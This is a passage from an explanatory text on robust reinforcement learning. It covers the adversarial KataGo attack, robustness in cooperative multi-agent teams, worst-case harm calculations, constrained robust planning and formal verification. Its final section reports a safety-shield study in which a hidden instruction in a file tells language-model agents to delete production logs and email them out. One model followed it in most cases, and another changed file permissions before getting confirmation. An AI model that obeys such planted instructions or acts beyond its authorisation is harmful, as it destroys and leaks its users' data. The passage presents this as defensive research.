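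During training, the adversaries could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, which real opponents may not be able to do. However, the original attack also worked against other Go programs without retraining. Tseng and colleagues point out that robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because the rules limit what an opponent can do and the programs are far better than any human.

### What 82,620 experiments found about cooperating teams

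Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams of agents that train under normal conditions and then face disturbances. They trained 34 versions of the agents on each of 18 tasks, involving robot hands, drone swarms, traffic signals and electricity networks. They changed one training setting at a time and trained each version from five random starting points.

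The study evaluated every team in 27 ways. One evaluation had no disturbance. Thirteen measured *robustness*, the team's performance during a disturbance, and thirteen measured *resilience*, its performance when starting from the state a disturbance had left it in. The 82,620 experiments are therefore repeated evaluations of 3,060 trained teams.

Six of the thirteen disturbances corrupted what the agents observed and six corrupted their actions. These ranged from random noise to attacks that another network had learned. The thirteenth changed the environment, for example an object's mass or velocity.

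Teams that did well in normal conditions usually also did well under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as disturbances reduced performance more. Normal performance is therefore a poor guide to how a team will cope with serious problems. Robustness also kept changing during training after normal performance had levelled off, so two versions of a team with the same normal score could differ in robustness.

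Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not reliably carry over to another. A team that coped well with corrupted actions might fail when its observations were wrong. Li and colleagues call the three kinds of disturbance uncorrelated, but their statistical test shows only that correlations between kinds are significantly lower than correlations within a kind.

They also found that a team that coped with a disturbance to every agent did not necessarily cope with a disturbance to just one. The single-agent disturbances were twice as large as the team-wide ones, though, so size may explain part of the difference.

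Most of these robustness scores are averages. A team that earns 100 under nine disturbances and 0 under a tenth has the same average, 90, as a team that earns 90 under all ten. For a safety decision, that difference may matter most.

Environment changes are the exception, because Li and colleagues tested them by randomly sampling 50 settings and reporting the worst result. That result is a found failure, but random sampling also supports a statistical statement. Fifty samples would miss every disastrous setting about 60 per cent of the time if 1 per cent of settings were disastrous, and about 8 per cent of the time if 5 per cent were. Leaving aside random variation within each run, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 6 per cent of settings are worse than the worst one found. How much worse those settings might be remains unknown.

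Choosing the best training settings for each task improved robustness by 34.78 per cent on average. Some of this gain may be luck, because the researchers chose the settings using scores that included robustness. The same settings also helped teams trained with a method designed for robustness, which suggests the gain is at least partly real.

### When return hides harm

Even an exact worst-case return can conceal a serious risk, because it combines harm and benefit in a single number. To find the worst-case probability of a collision, an evaluator can use the robust Bellman equation with a different reward, 1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. Nature now maximises instead of minimising. With a radius of 0.02, this gives

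c(junction 2) = 0.04

c(junction 1) = 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0784

The worst-case collision probability is therefore 7.84 per cent, compared with 3.96 per cent in the nominal model. One cannot infer this probability from the worst-case return of 2.16, because a very slow route that always earns 2.16 has no collisions.

A larger reward can make a dangerous policy pass a worst-case test. Suppose the load is urgent and a delivery earns 20 instead of 10. The worst-case value of crossing rises to 20 × 0.9216 − 90 × 0.0784 = 11.38, while the collision risk stays the same. A firm that requires a worst-case value of at least 4 would reject crossing for an ordinary load and approve it for an urgent one.

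An evaluator also can't find the worst-case harm from the kernel that minimises return. Suppose a crossing can end in a stall that blocks the junction for hours, which costs the firm 100 but injures nobody. Stalls never happen in the nominal model. The kernel that minimises return moves 0.02 of probability at each junction to a stall, because a stall costs more than a collision. The collision probability under this kernel is 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.02, or 3.92 per cent, slightly below the nominal figure because fewer runs reach the second junction. Another kernel in the same set gives a collision probability of 7.84 per cent.

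### Why limits on harm make planning harder

Designers can require a policy to keep harm below a limit under every kernel in the set, and then look for the policy with the highest worst-case return among those that qualify. Finding a good policy is much harder than checking a fixed one. For a rectangular set, the check only requires solving one robust Bellman equation for the return and one for each type of harm.

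The usual approach turns each limit into a penalty. Training subtracts a weight times the amount of harm from the return, and raises the weight if the policy exceeds the limit. In ordinary problems, under mild conditions, the right weight gives the same best value as the limit itself, a property called *strong duality*. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that strong duality can fail when the transition kernel is uncertain.

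The example has two states, which one can picture as a machine that is either working or under inspection. The machine earns 1 for each step of work. Safety rules require enough inspections, so each step of inspection earns 1 on a separate safety score. While working, the machine can keep working or request an inspection, which starts with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step of inspection, it returns to work. The discount factor is 0.5.

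The worst kernel for output is the one where inspections start most often, and the worst kernel for safety is the one where they start least often. If u is a policy's worst-case safety score, its worst-case output works out at

3 / (1 + u) − 1

Suppose the safety score must be at least 0.2. Among policies without memory, the best one requests an inspection about 89 per cent of the time and has a worst-case output of 1.50. Penalizing missed inspections never produces this policy. Because the output curve bends upwards, output plus any fixed penalty times u is always highest at one end of the curve. Below a certain penalty the machine never requests an inspection, and above it the machine always does, with an output of about 1.45. If the starting probability were known, output and safety would always add up to 2, so the curve would be a straight line and the right penalty would give the correct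 value.

A policy with memory can raise the worst-case output slightly, from 1.50 to 1.51. At the start of each run, the policy can commit with probability 0.9 to requesting inspections at every opportunity, and otherwise to requesting none. This meets the limit because the limit applies only to the average, but it leaves one run in ten with no inspections at all, which the safety rules were presumably meant to prevent.

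*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) traces the general problem to the set of state-action visit frequencies that policies can achieve. In an ordinary problem, this set is convex, which makes the problem suitable for linear programming. When each policy has its own worst-case transition kernel, the set may not be convex.

Kitamura and colleagues prove a stronger result. Even with an (s,a)-rectangular set, merely deciding whether *any* policy satisfies several worst-case limits is NP-hard.

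Ma and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use penalty weights to trade harm against return. If the current policy exceeds a harm limit in the worst case, training reduces that harm. Otherwise, training tries to increase the return. The method keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. In a grid test where moves never slip during training but may slip afterwards, a non-robust version could break the worst-case safety limit by taking a short path past obstacles, while a longer path stayed within the limit.

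The method's guarantee allows the final policy to exceed the limits by an amount that grows with the size of the uncertainty set. Designers who need a strict limit should therefore evaluate the final policy separately. This evaluation is the easy part of the problem when the uncertainty set is rectangular.

### Formal verification and language-model agents

*Formal verification* means proving that a model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement, such as "the vehicle collides in at most 8 per cent of runs". If the model gives an interval for each transition probability, the proof for a policy can use the worst-case calculation above. When the probabilities of crossing and colliding can each be up to 0.02 above or below their nominal values, the vehicle meets a limit of 8 per cent but fails a limit of 5 per cent. The proof applies to the real warehouse only if the intervals contain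 the true probabilities.

Baheri and Wei compare several ways to get and use these intervals. Badings and colleagues derive them from samples, so that they hold with a chosen probability, and Suilen and colleagues update them with Bayesian statistics. Reed and Lahijanian compute a set of safe policies instead of one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a shield that permits exactly the policies that are safe under every kernel in the uncertainty set.

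Baheri and Wei's own shield needs no control over how the data are collected. They tested it in a simulated file system where an agent must make an authorised change and a tool call misfires with probability 0.12. The shield tracks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has received confirmation. The data came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never did anything harmful.

A simpler shield treated the observed frequencies as exact. Harmful outcomes never appeared in the records, so it gave them a probability of zero, certified zero risk and blocked nothing. An adversary then caused harm in every run. The robust shield was designed to allow for an untried action leading to any outcome the designers had listed as possible. It also certified zero risk, but the adversary never caused harm. The robust shield forbade only 4.2 per cent of the state-action pairs, whereas a rule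 against any action with fewer than ten observations forbade 80.2 per cent.

They then replaced the scripted agent with three small open-weight language models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), each run at two randomness settings. In each episode, the first file had a 30 per cent chance of containing a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table gives results for the less random setting, over 150 episodes per model.

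| Model | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The largest model caused harm only when it encountered the hidden instruction, which it followed in 31 of 39 cases. The middle model succeeded more often with the shield because it tended to change file permissions before getting confirmation. When the shield blocked that call and prompted the model again, the model often got the confirmation.

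The 1,050 shielded episodes, including those with the scripted agent, produced no harmful outcomes. By itself, this record shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the average rate of harm was below about 0.3 per cent under these test conditions. The shield's certificate, however, covers *any* agent behind it, including much stronger models and attacks nobody has tried.

That wider guarantee depends on the designers' description of the system. They have to list every possible outcome of each tool call and record every fact that affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test detected the omission in four of the seven rows with enough data. The test can reveal a missing fact but can't prove that none is missing. The certificate also doesn't cover harm that the designers left out of their definition. If they define harm as deleting or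 leaking files, an agent that writes dangerously wrong data into the right file stays within the limit.
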